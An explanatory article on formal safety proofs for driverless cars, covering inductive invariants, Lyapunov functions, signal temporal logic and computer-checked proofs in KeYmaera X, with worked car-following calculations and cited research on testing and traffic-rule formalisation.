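# Formal safety guarantees for autonomous vehicles: inductive invariants and Lyapunov functions

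## What does it mean to guarantee that a driverless car is safe?

A formal safety guarantee for a driverless car is a mathematical proof about a model of that car. The model describes how the car moves, how its software reacts and what the surrounding traffic may do. The proof shows that nothing the model allows leads to a collision or any other outcome the engineers have declared unsafe. Two mathematical objects are central to proofs that must hold for unlimited time. An inductive invariant is a set of states that the car cannot leave and that contains every starting state and no unsafe one. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that decreases along every motion, as a pendulum's energy does through friction. It shows that errors, such as an offset from the middle of the lane, die out.

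### States, controllers and closed loops

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that determine how it will evolve. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough for many purposes, regardless of how the car got there. A *differential equation* gives the rate at which each of those numbers changes, based on their current values. The car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, and its speed changes at a rate equal to its acceleration. Given the starting state and the acceleration at every moment, we can calculate the whole motion.

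The *controller* is the part of the software that takes in measurements and sets the accelerator, brakes and steering. A *disturbance* is any influence on the motion other than the controller's commands, such as a gust of wind, a slope or another driver's braking. The *closed loop* is the vehicle, its controller and its surroundings, treated as one evolving system. Each command changes the motion, which changes the next measurements, which change the next command. Open-loop control has no such feedback. If the steering follows a timetable fixed in advance, a tiny error in the car's heading goes uncorrected and the car drifts across the lane. A safety guarantee has to cover the closed loop, because a car with good brakes and bug-free software can still crash if the software applies the brakes too late for them to stop the car in time.

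A driverless car's computer reads the sensors, works out a command and holds that command until its next cycle, while the car keeps moving. A system that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion in this way is a *hybrid system*. With a half-second cycle, a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m under a command based on old measurements. In *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a lecture course at the University of Illinois, Mitra (2026) presents a deliberately crude model of automatic emergency braking and lists what it leaves out, including the timing of the control loop, friction, sensing errors and the uncertain behaviour of the car in front.

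### Two examples: car following and lane keeping

In car following, a driverless car, which engineers call the ego car, drives behind another car in the same lane. Three numbers make up the state: the distance d between the two cars' position points, the speed v of the ego car and the speed w of the car ahead. Their differential equations are

d′ = w − v,  v′ = a,  w′ = b,

where the prime marks a rate of change. The controller chooses the ego car's acceleration a. The acceleration b belongs to the driver ahead and is therefore a disturbance. Neither car reverses.

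| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the ego car at the start | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Speed of the car ahead at the start | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| Braking that the ego car can always achieve | 5 m/s² |
| Greatest acceleration of the ego car | 2 m/s² |
| Hardest braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |
| Longest time between two actions of the controller | 0.5 s |
| Collision | position points less than 5 m apart |

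The 5 m in the last row allows for the length of a car. The figures are deliberately unfavorable to the ego car, which starts out faster than the car ahead and has weaker brakes. The table sets no upper limit on the other car's acceleration, because speeding up only takes it further away. It also gives no starting distance, because the proof must use an inductive invariant to find how large that distance must be.

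Lane keeping concerns the car's sideways motion. The state consists of the car's distance from the centre line of its lane, the angle between its heading and the lane's direction, and the rates at which both change. The controller steers the car, and crosswinds, banked road surfaces and bends act as disturbances. The unsafe states are those in which any part of the car is outside the lane. The car also has a target, which is to follow the centre line and return to it after a gust pushes the car aside, preferably without swinging from side to side.

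### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements on a system into *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. Mitra's examples of safety properties are that a car's distance to the car ahead never falls to zero and that its speed never exceeds a limit. His example of a liveness property is that the car eventually catches up to within a set distance of the car ahead. In lane keeping, the safety property is that the car never leaves the lane, and the liveness property is that it eventually gets back close to the centre.

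A finite recording can show that a car violated a safety property, because it can end with the crash, but it cannot show that the car violated a liveness property, because the required event might still happen later. Vehicles need both kinds of property, since a car that never leaves its parking space will never run into the car ahead, but it is not useful. Engineers often write both kinds of requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what holds always or eventually.

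### Robust safety

Nobody can list in advance what the other driver will do, so the definition of safety has to range over everything that the other driver might do. Fix the controller first. Then choose a set X₀ of starting states, a set D of permitted disturbances and a set U of unsafe states. The closed loop has *robust safety* if

for every starting state in X₀, for every disturbance that stays within D, and for every time t ≥ 0, the state at time t lies outside U.

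The definition includes errors in the model, such as tyre grip somewhat below the assumed value, and states bounds on them, as it does for gusts and braking drivers.

The car-following example shows why the guarantee must cover every disturbance. Let the cars start 60 m apart, and let the controller hold its speed for the first half second, then brake at 5 m/s² for as long as the ego car is faster than the car ahead. If the car ahead keeps to 25 m/s, the ego car matches its speed after 1.5 s and the distance settles at 55 m. If the car ahead instead brakes at 8 m/s² from the first instant, it stops after about 3.1 s, having covered 39 m. The ego car brakes as hard as it can but still comes within 5 m after about 4.4 s, moving at more than 10 m/s. Only the behaviour of the car ahead differs between the two cases, so even a thousand tests behind a steady driver would not have revealed the problem.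 A start at 60 m does not belong in X₀ for this controller, because the distance is not safe under every disturbance.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. The controller is fixed before the disturbance is chosen, so the same controller must handle every permitted disturbance without advance notice. It would be much weaker to claim that each disturbance has some suitable response, because that response could be to brake before the car ahead does. The guarantee must hold at "every time", so a proof that covers only the next ten seconds is not enough. It also involves no probabilities, so a single permitted braking pattern that ends in a crash refutes the claim, however rare that pattern is.

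The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of sets. If D left out braking harder than 4 m/s², the theorem would be easier to prove but would not cover an emergency stop. X₀ cannot contain every starting state either. From a distance of 6 m at the example's speeds, the ego car needs at least a second to lose its surplus 5 m/s and closes 2.5 m in that time, so no controller can prevent a collision, even if the driver ahead holds a steady speed. The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable collisions also matters legally. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, count drawing it among the main difficulties of certification and point to a German law of 2021 whose rules for accident-prevention systems depend on whether damage is unavoidable.

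### Why testing is not enough

Testing covers a finite number of runs of a system, while a proof covers every run of a model. Mitra points out that checking individual runs can help to find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists. He gives the example of a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule eventually leads to 1 from every starting number up to 2⁷⁰, but whether this holds for all numbers is still an open problem.

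For a small enough system, exhaustive testing is a proof. A traffic light has three states, and a computer can check every transition between them. The car-following example has infinitely many states, and in each one the driver ahead can brake in infinitely many ways, so a proof has to reason about sets of states at once.

Testing is nevertheless very good at finding faults, though a test that finds none is much less informative. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes a search for failures in the software of a real autonomous vehicle, in a scenario where a pedestrian hesitates while crossing the road. More than 1,000 simulated runs turned up several dozen safety violations. The researchers then repeated selected cases on a test track with a robotic dummy, which led to several unsafe runs and one collision.

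Another problem with testing on public roads is that the worst events are rare. Drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than that. At the human rate, that distance would bring three deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in twenty. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. The distance is a lower bound because the calculation assumes no deaths.

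Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and states that this is still too little for a statistically significant result on deaths. It is enough for more common events. In the company's own analysis, based on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a statistically significant difference. The mileage argument therefore applies mainly to rare, severe failures. It is stronger when the software changes, because most of Waymo's figures pool successive releases, and the newest release alone would have far fewer miles. Zhao and colleagues also point out that another mile on a quiet motorway that the car has driven many times adds very little evidence.

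A proof does not rely on sampling, so it avoids the large amount of testing that rare events require, but its conclusion depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues scored formal methods, simulation with sampled scenarios and road tests, and judged formal methods best on coverage of scenarios and worst on realism. That seems right, and the weakness in realism is why a proof cannot replace the test track. A proof can, however, replace vague confidence with a list of assumptions that people can check. Mitra calls the discovery of such assumptions a valuable side-effect of verification. In his braking example, they relate the initial speed, the braking power and the distance at which the sensor detects an obstacle.

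### Which parts of a driving system the proofs cover

Much driving software is modular. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing such systems, distinguishes four modules in packages such as Apollo and Autoware. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning computes a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering and acceleration commands.

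Proofs have mostly addressed the control end of this chain, where a few differential equations can describe the physics and "unsafe" can be defined geometrically. According to Zhao and colleagues, most approaches to guaranteeing the safety of an automated vehicle's motion use formal methods, especially reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system can reach. Researchers have also studied planning and decision-making extensively. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes wide use of model checking, which searches all states of a model by computer, and of theorem proving to show that a vehicle's decision model meets safety and legal requirements.

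Perception is much harder to verify because no equation describes what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so there is no obvious theorem to prove about the neural network that has to recognise one. Fremont and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing verification methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. The 2025 survey still reports scaling problems in systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. The methods it describes give up completeness to gain speed, so they may fail to confirm that a safe system is safe.

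Even for control, a proof about a model does not automatically apply to the software in the car. Researchers have verified adaptive cruise control (the commercial name for car following) and obstacle avoidance for robots, but *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) finds that few works verify the controller code of a practical driving system. Nearly all proofs about control also assume that the output of perception is correct. In the car-following example, the controller relies on the distance d. If the sensors report 90 m when the true distance is 60 m, the car may crash even though the theorem is correct.

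## Why is it not enough to specify how the car should behave?

A *behavioural specification* is a requirement on the driving that an observer can check by watching the car over time, such as "never exceed the speed limit" or "stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead". Proofs and tests both need specifications to define unacceptable driving. But a car can satisfy its specification at every moment so far and still be a second away from a crash that its brakes can no longer prevent.

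### Pass criteria and traffic rules

The simplest specifications are the pass criteria of scenario tests. Engineers choose a traffic situation, such as another car cutting in, and let the software drive through it in a simulator or on a test track. The run counts as a pass if, for example, the car does not collide with anything. The situation needs an exact description, because otherwise two laboratories that both test "a cut-in" may test different things. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) provides such descriptions for a class of dangerous situations in ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing.

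Traffic law is another source of specifications, but its wording is too vague for a computer. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic laws, requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. In his thesis, *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi (2019) asks how large that distance is. He also translates German overtaking rules into linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and checks records of driving against the resulting formulas in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi and Immler (2020) define the safe distance numerically and prove the definition correct.

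The most detailed attempt covers German motorways. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) collected rules from statutes and court decisions, restated each one in precise German-law terms that lawyers could review, and wrote it as a formula with explicit time limits. Their safe-distance rule applies whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane. The required distance is the follower's stopping distance, including the stretch it covers before its brakes act, minus the leader's stopping distance. The one exception is that the follower has three seconds to restore this distance after another vehicle cuts in.

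The researchers applied their rules to several seconds of recorded driving from each of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Violations are evidently common in ordinary traffic, so most of them don't lead to a crash. But a car can also obey a rule and still be far from safe.

### Signal temporal logic

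*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, is a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as speeds and distances. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, found that researchers prefer it to other logics for writing down the rules of the road. They give the speed limit as an example:

G_[0,T] ( v(t) < v_max ).

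Read aloud, this is "globally, at every time t from 0 to T, the speed at time t is below the maximum", where T is the length of the drive under evaluation. Other operators stand for "eventually" and "until", as in "stay below 25 mph until the sign that ends the work zone". For the car-following example, the requirement is

G_[0,∞) ( d(t) ≥ 5 ),

or "at every time from now on, the position points of the two cars are at least 5 m apart".

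STL also gives each drive a *robustness score*, which measures by how much the drive satisfies or violates such a formula. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as a signed distance, positive on the permitted side of the limit and negative on the other. At a single moment, the score of "d ≥ 5" is d − 5. The score of an "always" formula is the smallest value over the period, and that of an "eventually" formula is the largest. In the example with a 60 m start, the drive behind the steady driver scores 50 m, because the distance never falls below 55 m. The drive behind the braking driver scores less than zero.

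The score is quick to compute, and it turns a yes-or-no question into a quantity a computer can optimise. A testing tool can search for the drive with the lowest score, and a controller can look for commands that raise the score. Researchers are still building STL into controllers, as in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

### A state that satisfies the rule and leads to a crash

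Suppose the two cars are 25 m apart, with the ego car driving at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 10 m/s. The rule "at least 5 m apart" holds with 20 m to spare. But the ego car is closing in at 20 m/s, and its brakes reduce its speed by only 5 m/s each second. It needs four seconds to match the speed of the car ahead. The closing speed averages 10 m/s over that time, so the distance would have to shrink by 40 m, twice the 20 m available.

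The cars crash even if the ego car brakes fully at once and the car ahead never brakes. After 1.2 s they are 5 m apart and still closing at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Brakes twice as strong would barely avoid the collision, but the model does not guarantee such brakes. Robotics researchers call such a state an *inevitable collision state*, which Mehdipour and colleagues describe as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the ego vehicle takes.

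The robustness score gives little warning. It is 20 m in the doomed state, and a recording of the first second of braking still passes with 2.5 m to spare. Yet a car stopped 6 m behind another stationary car in a traffic jam scores only 1 m. These scores are a problem for Parameshwaran and Wang's (2024) claim, in *Safety Verification and Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles based on Signal Temporal Logic*, that higher robustness values indicate a safer system. Their method scores the planning software's proposed trajectories before the car drives them, which is much better than scoring recordings afterwards, but the score covers only the length of the plan. From the doomed state, a one-second plan of full braking passes and a two-second plan fails. To rule out a later crash, a plan would have to allow for the worst that the driver ahead might do and continue until the ego car had stopped, which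 takes six seconds of braking from 30 m/s.

One reply is that "at least 5 m apart" is simply a poor rule. Rizaldi points out that an earlier project on verifying a controller assumed a safe distance of 5 m, which he calls a heuristic with no guarantee. The German motorway rule is far better. With the values that Maierhofer and colleagues used, including braking at 10 m/s² for the ego car and a reaction time of 0.3 s, it requires a gap of about 49 m between the bumpers. In the doomed state the gap is about 20 m, so checking the rule would reveal the danger before the crash.

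However, the rule excuses the ego car for three seconds after another car begins to cut in, and the crash takes 1.2 s. The ego car could therefore crash without ever violating the safe-distance rule. This is sensible as law, because the other driver caused the accident, but a rule that assigns blame fairly does not necessarily prevent collisions.

### Are invariants and Lyapunov functions really stronger?

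An inductive invariant covers every run of the model, without a time limit, whereas a monitor, a program that checks a formula against the driving, evaluates one finite run at a time. The proof also applies from every state in the invariant set, not only from the planned starting states. The invariant also provides a test that the car can apply to its current state. The software inserts the distance and the two speeds into an inequality, and if the inequality holds, no future that the model permits contains a collision. The doomed state fails this test while the cars are still 25 m apart.

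A Lyapunov function offers a similar test for lane keeping. The software calculates the function's value from the car's current offset and heading and how fast each is changing. Because that value can only fall, it limits how large later errors can become.

Much of this strength, though, comes from having a proof, and a temporal formula can be proved too. If "always at least 5 m apart" holds on every run, from every permitted start and under every permitted disturbance, the car has the same robust safety that an invariant is meant to establish. The set of all states visited on those runs is then an inductive invariant. It contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and no run can leave it, because whatever state a run visits next is also in the set. The formula holds on every run exactly when an inductive invariant exists, so neither is logically stronger than the other.

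In *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, Arechiga (2019) wrote a set of STL contracts for driving software, designed to guarantee collision-free traffic if every participant keeps to them. He also offers preliminary evidence that they are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for human drivers. The guarantee depends on everyone's compliance and on a link between individual behaviour and the absence of collisions. A fair comparison is therefore between a formula that someone has proved and one that someone has only checked on recordings. Formulas in the richer logics are often only checked on recordings. In the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues, every paper that carried out formal verification specified a plain safety property.

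An invariant differs in that engineers can test whether the car's present state belongs to it. A theorem about all runs from the permitted starting states doesn't cover a car that has ended up somewhere else, perhaps after a gust stronger than the model allows. But if the car's present state lies in the invariant, the guarantee applies from now on, provided the disturbances return to their limits. Some requirements need this kind of information about states. Zhao and colleagues give the example that a car should always be able to return to the right-most lane within five seconds. A recording shows only what the car did, not what it could have done, so to check this requirement engineers have to work out the set of states from which the return is possible.

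### An invariant still needs a specification

An invariant is evidence that a car meets a specification, so it is worthless without a specification. For example, the set of all possible states is an invariant of every system, because a system can never leave it, but it includes all the crashes. Sogokon and Suri explain in *Autonomous Systems*, a research poster from Lancaster University, that the typical way to prove a safety specification is to find a suitable invariant. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) specifies the duties of vehicles as contracts and traffic rules as temporal formulas, and proves safety by showing that the combined contracts form an inductive invariant.

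Neither the formula nor the invariant can show that the specification was the right one. Mehdipour and colleagues note that "stay in the lane at all times", though technically a safety property, is not a sensible requirement, since drivers have to change lanes to turn left. In an emergency, leaving the lane may be the only way to avoid a collision. Fremont and colleagues similarly accept that a car in difficulty may have to stop in a no-parking zone. Because such rules can conflict, they must be ranked by priority, and there is no consensus on the ranking.

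Numerical limits are also hard to choose. It is not obvious which combinations of speed and distance look dangerous to a pedestrian, so a proof that the car always keeps a chosen clearance may use the wrong clearance. *ReasonSTL* (2026) attempts to translate ordinary language into STL by machine learning, but better translation would help only in part, because a faithful translation keeps any mistakes in the original rule.

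Progress must also be proved, because an invariant of safe states shows only that the car stays safe. Sogokon and Suri's poster includes a formula that also requires the car to reach a target by a deadline. Proving that the car arrives requires a quantity that changes in the right direction, such as a remaining distance that shrinks by at least a fixed amount each second. Lyapunov functions rely on the same kind of argument.

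Many traffic rules also depend on more than the present positions and speeds. For example, whether the three-second exception for cutting in applies depends on when the other car began to move across. Engineers can add a timer to the state so that an invariant can cover the deadline. Another of the German rules forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a car ahead is about to enter it from a slip road, and the rule's formula refers to what that car will do later. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* avoids these complications by covering only rules of the safety type, whereas some other approaches also allow "eventually" and "until".

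### Finding difficult tests with invariant sets

Invariants can also make testing more informative. If a search for crashes starts from a state where a crash is unavoidable, every controller fails, so the failures don't show how good any of them is. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018) wanted starting states from which staying safe is difficult but possible.

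They computed a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states from which some controller can satisfy the specification forever. For each state in the set, some command keeps the next state in the set under every permitted disturbance. If the car starts inside the set and violates the specification, the controller is at fault, because a better one would have avoided the violation. The researchers took starting states from the edge of the set and from its interior. They chose disturbances by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. They worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the states from which the surroundings can force a violation whatever the controller does, and the disturbances that force it. From other states, they used simpler rules to push the car towards states where a violation can be forced.

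For cruise control, the specification required the ego car to stay at least 4 m behind the car ahead, and at least as far back as it would travel in 1.7 s at its current speed. The car ahead could brake at no more than about 1 m/s². For lane keeping at 20 m/s, a 2 m wide car in a 3.8 m lane had 0.9 m of room on each side, and bends in the road were the disturbance. The researchers tested three designs for each task, with three versions of each design. A proportional controller responds to the current error, a proportional-integral controller also responds to the accumulated error, and a model predictive controller optimises its commands over several future steps. None was carefully tuned, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the three designs.

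When the car ahead braked as hard as the model allowed, two of the proportional cruise controllers crashed in every run, while the two predictive controllers that looked furthest ahead crashed in 13% to 15% of runs. Lane-keeping tests without generated bends showed no difference between the predictive controllers with the shortest and longest planning horizons, because neither left the lane. With bends chosen to cause trouble, the controller with the shortest horizon left the lane in every run, and the one with the longest left it in about 1% of runs or fewer.

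The hardest starting states were sometimes in the interior of the set rather than at its edge. When the car ahead was slowing down, interior starts often produced more violations of the cruise-control specification, because the extra room led the controllers to speed up and then approach the slower car too fast. When the car ahead was speeding up, starts at the edge usually produced more violations. The researchers concluded that edge cases reveal failures soon after the start, whereas persistent disturbances reveal failures that build up over time.

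They also tested Comma AI's open-source driving software. The cruise control never crashed, but it followed too closely and so violated the specification in 15% to 56% of runs, depending on the starting states and the behaviour of the car ahead. The same runs would all pass if the specification were only "do not crash", so the choice of specification matters a great deal. The software dated from 2018 or earlier and drove a simplified model of a car, so the percentages do not describe its performance on the road.

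For comparison, the researchers used S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for violations of temporal formulas by random sampling. It found a violation by the Comma AI software in 68% of its searches, but the violation started inside the invariant set in only 51%. In the remaining 17%, the search did not show whether the software had failed or the task had been impossible. S-TaLiRo is more general, because it accepts rich STL formulas and systems whose inner workings are unknown. The invariant-set method works only for safety properties, and only when the equations of motion are known and simple enough for a computer to calculate the set. Chou and colleagues therefore propose using it to supply starting points for tools such as S-TaLiRo.

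## How does an inductive invariant prove that a car never collides?

To prove that a car never collides, engineers choose a set S of states and prove three statements about it. With X₀ and U again as the sets of starting and unsafe states, these *proof obligations* are:

- **Start:** every state in X₀ lies in S.
- **Step:** if the car is in S when the controller makes a decision, it stays in S until the next decision, whatever the permitted disturbances do.
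- **Exclusion:** no state in U lies in S.

The proof covers unlimited time by mathematical induction. The car begins in S, and the step obligation keeps it there through the second decision. The obligation then applies again from that decision and from every later one, so the car never leaves S. Because this holds for a trip of any length, engineers only have to examine a single control period, although they have to do so for every state in S.

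In the car-following example, S has to be smaller than the set of all states that satisfy the safety requirement, d ≥ 5. That full set meets the start and exclusion obligations but fails the step obligation, because it includes states from which d will inevitably fall below 5, such as the one 25 m behind a much slower car. S must exclude all such states but still contain the starting states.

### Checking the boundary

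Between decisions the car moves continuously, so the step obligation covers infinitely many moments. If the acceleration is constant, we can solve the differential equations and check the whole motion. The equations for most other motions have no convenient solution. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo published a condition that makes solving the equations unnecessary.

Suppose that S consists of the states s where some function F(s) is at least zero, so that F is zero on the boundary. The state moves according to s′ = f(s). Nagumo's condition for such a set is

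∇F(s) · f(s) ≥ 0 at every state s where F(s) = 0.

The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which F rises with each state variable, and its product with f(s) is the rate at which F changes along the motion. The condition therefore requires that F is not falling at the boundary. S can be pictured as a fenced field on a map of all the states, with an arrow at each point showing where the state is heading. A motion can leave the field only by crossing the fence, which is impossible if every arrow on the fence points inwards or along it. The arrows in the middle of the field don't matter. With disturbances, each point on the fence has one arrow for each permitted disturbance, and all of them must point inwards or along the fence.

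The condition requires that the equations determine the motion uniquely from each state and that F have a non-zero slope at the boundary. For example, F = −x² violates the second requirement. It describes a set that contains only the point x = 0, and its slope there is zero, so every motion passes the test, including one that leaves the point at once.

The proof is harder for a car controlled by a computer, because the arrow at the fence depends on a command that the controller chose earlier, in a different state. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, solve this by treating commands chosen near the fence separately from those chosen further away. A command chosen near a stretch of fence must make every arrow on that stretch point inwards or along the fence. A command chosen further away may push the state towards the fence, but the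 controller has to decide again before the state can get there. If the state is at least 2 units from the fence and moves at no more than 4 units per second, a decision every half second is enough.

A *barrier certificate* is a function h that satisfies all three obligations. It is at least zero in every starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and not falling wherever it equals zero. The invariant is the set of states where h ≥ 0.

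For example, suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² towards a stationary obstacle at distance x. From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so we can try h = x − v²/10. This is negative if the car reaches the obstacle while still moving. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −5, so

h′ = −v − (2v/10)(−5) = −v + v = 0.

On a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis, the boundary h = 0 is a curve that starts at the origin and passes through the point at 90 m and 30 m/s. A braking car that starts on this curve follows it down and stops exactly at the obstacle. If the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², the same calculation gives h′ = −0.2v, so a moving car on the curve leaves the safe region. The certificate correctly fails, because the car would hit the obstacle.

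### The car-following invariant

In car following the obstacle is itself moving, and the worst it can do is brake at 8 m/s² until it stops. This suggests an invariant with two conditions: the cars are apart now, and they would still be apart if both braked to a standstill. In symbols,

d ≥ 5 and h ≥ 0, where h = d − 5 + w²/16 − v²/10.

The term w²/16 is the braking distance of the car ahead at 8 m/s², and v²/10 is that of the ego car at 5 m/s². The stopping margin, h, is the distance between the two stopping points minus the 5 m that the cars need.

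At the example's starting speeds, the car ahead needs 25²/16 = 39.06 m to stop and the ego car needs 30²/10 = 90 m. If the ego car brakes immediately, the initial distance must be at least 5 + 90 − 39.06 = 55.94 m.

Other commands need more room, because the controller cannot correct them for up to half a second. If the ego car holds its speed, it covers 30 × 0.5 = 15 m before it can start to brake. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 15 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31²/10 = 96.1 m to stop.

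| Command for the next half second | Calculation | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 5 + 90 − 39.06 | 55.9 m |
| Hold the speed | 5 + 15 + 90 − 39.06 | 70.9 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5 + 15.25 + 96.1 − 39.06 | 77.3 m |

The controller recalculates these distances from the current speeds at every decision. It may choose any command for which the distance is sufficient, and if there is none, it brakes. In the earlier example, the car crashed from a 60 m start because the controller held its speed for the first half second, which requires 70.9 m. The 60 m would have been enough if the car had braked at once.

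To check the step obligation, we need the rate at which the stopping margin changes. With a as the ego car's acceleration and b as the acceleration of the car ahead,

h′ = (w − v) + wb/8 − va/5 = w(1 + b/8) − v(1 + a/5).

The part with w is never negative, because the car ahead cannot brake harder than 8 m/s². The part with v is zero when the ego car brakes at 5 m/s², because a car's stopping point stays fixed while it brakes at the assumed rate. The margin therefore never shrinks while the ego car brakes at this rate. If the ego car holds its speed, the margin shrinks by at most 1 m for each metre it travels, or 15 m in half a second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², the margin shrinks by at most 1.4 m for each metre, or 1.4 × 15.25 = 21.35 m in half a second. These losses equal the differences between the distances in the table.

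All three obligations now follow:

- **Start:** X₀ contains the states with a distance of at least 55.94 m at the example's speeds, where both conditions hold.
- **Step:** The controller holds its speed or accelerates only if the margin can absorb the largest possible loss, so h stays at or above zero throughout the period. It remains to show that d cannot fall below 5. If d = 5 and h ≥ 0, then w²/16 is at least v²/10, so the car ahead is at least as fast as the ego car and the distance is not shrinking.
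- **Exclusion:** Every state in the set has d ≥ 5, and the unsafe states are those with d < 5.

The argument at d = 5 works only because the proof assumes that the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the ego car. Suppose instead that the ego car is driving at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while a car 6 m ahead is driving at 20 m/s and never brakes harder than 3 m/s². Their stopping points are more than 16 m apart, but the cars collide before they stop, because the ego car is closing in at 10 m/s with only 1 m to spare. A simple remedy is to assume that the car ahead can brake as hard as the ego car, even if it cannot.

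The invariant is less restrictive than the worst-case reasoning suggests, because the controller takes account of what the car ahead has done. If the ego car starts 60 m behind and brakes for half a second while the car ahead keeps to 25 m/s, the distance falls to 58.1 m, but the ego car slows to 27.5 m/s and the stopping margin grows from 4.1 m to 16.6 m. The controller may then hold this speed for the next half second, which would reduce the margin by at most 13.75 m. It still may not accelerate, because that could reduce the margin by 19.6 m. The same comparison of stopping distances gives the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for deciding which road user is responsible for a collision.

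### Proofs that a computer checks

It is easy to overlook a case in such arguments, so researchers write the model in a formal logic and let a computer check every step of the proof. *Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is a logic for programs that mix control decisions with differential equations. A program in dL can set a variable, choose an arbitrary value, test a condition and discard the runs that fail it, or follow a differential equation for any length of time within stated limits. It can also combine these actions in sequence, choose between them and repeat them. The typical safety claim is

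init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

In words, if the initial condition holds, then "safe" holds after every possible run of the program in the square brackets. The star means that the controller and the physical motion alternate any number of times, so the claim has no time limit. A run may end at any moment during the motion, so the claim also covers the moments between the controller's decisions.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the logic with a toy car that can set its velocity v instantly, makes a decision at least every T seconds and must keep its position p positive. The controller may choose any velocity with p + Tv > 0. For example, if p is 10 m and T is half a second, it may choose any velocity above −20 m/s. The invariant is p > 0. Because the program leaves the choice of velocity open, the proof covers every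 controller that respects the limit. A set of permitted actions like this is called a *control envelope*.

KeYmaera X is a program for proving dL formulas. Given an invariant, it turns the claim into the three proof obligations and breaks these down into statements about real numbers, which it can decide by algebra.

Prebet and colleagues used it to prove that a car on a motorway never hits the car ahead. Their model has these assumptions:

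- Two cars drive on a single straight lane, never reverse and never exceed a top speed.
- The ego car knows both positions and both speeds exactly.
- The ego car makes a decision at least every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals.
- The ego car can always brake at some guaranteed rate, and sometimes harder.
- The car ahead may change its acceleration at any time, and its hardest braking is at least as strong as the braking that the ego car can guarantee.
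- Commands take effect immediately.

The theorem is that if the cars start at least a car's length L apart, and their stopping points are also at least L apart, the cars stay at least L apart forever. All the quantities are symbols, so the proof covers any car length, reaction time or braking power that meets the assumptions, including the values in the car-following example. KeYmaera X checked the proof in about 21,000 steps, which took less than 15 seconds, not counting the human work of finding the invariant.

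The invariant is the one derived above, with a correction for the time until the next decision. In the example's numbers, an acceleration a requires a stopping margin of at least

(1 + a/5)(vT + aT²/2).

The required margin is 15 m if the car holds its speed and 21.35 m if it accelerates. The invariant replaces T with the time remaining before the next decision. As this time runs out, the required margin falls at least as fast as the actual margin can, so the inequality continues to hold.

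This is also why the reaction time may vary. If the controller decides early, the car has used only part of the margin reserved for the full period. Braking may vary for a similar reason, for example from 5 m/s² to 7 m/s², because at any rate above 5 m/s² the factor 1 + a/5 is negative and the margin grows. But the controller always calculates stopping distances with the guaranteed rate, since the extra braking power may not last. The theorem does not guarantee safety if the reaction takes longer than T or the brakes are weaker than the guaranteed rate.

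A second theorem covers a car that approaches from behind, where the ego car avoids a collision by accelerating. Prebet and colleagues describe the traffic from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the top speed. To this observer, a car at top speed is standing still, so the argument about stopping points applies again. The two theorems together do not guarantee safety for a car with others both ahead and behind, because one relies on braking and the other on accelerating. The researchers also used the results about the car ahead to find unsafe decisions in two neural networks.

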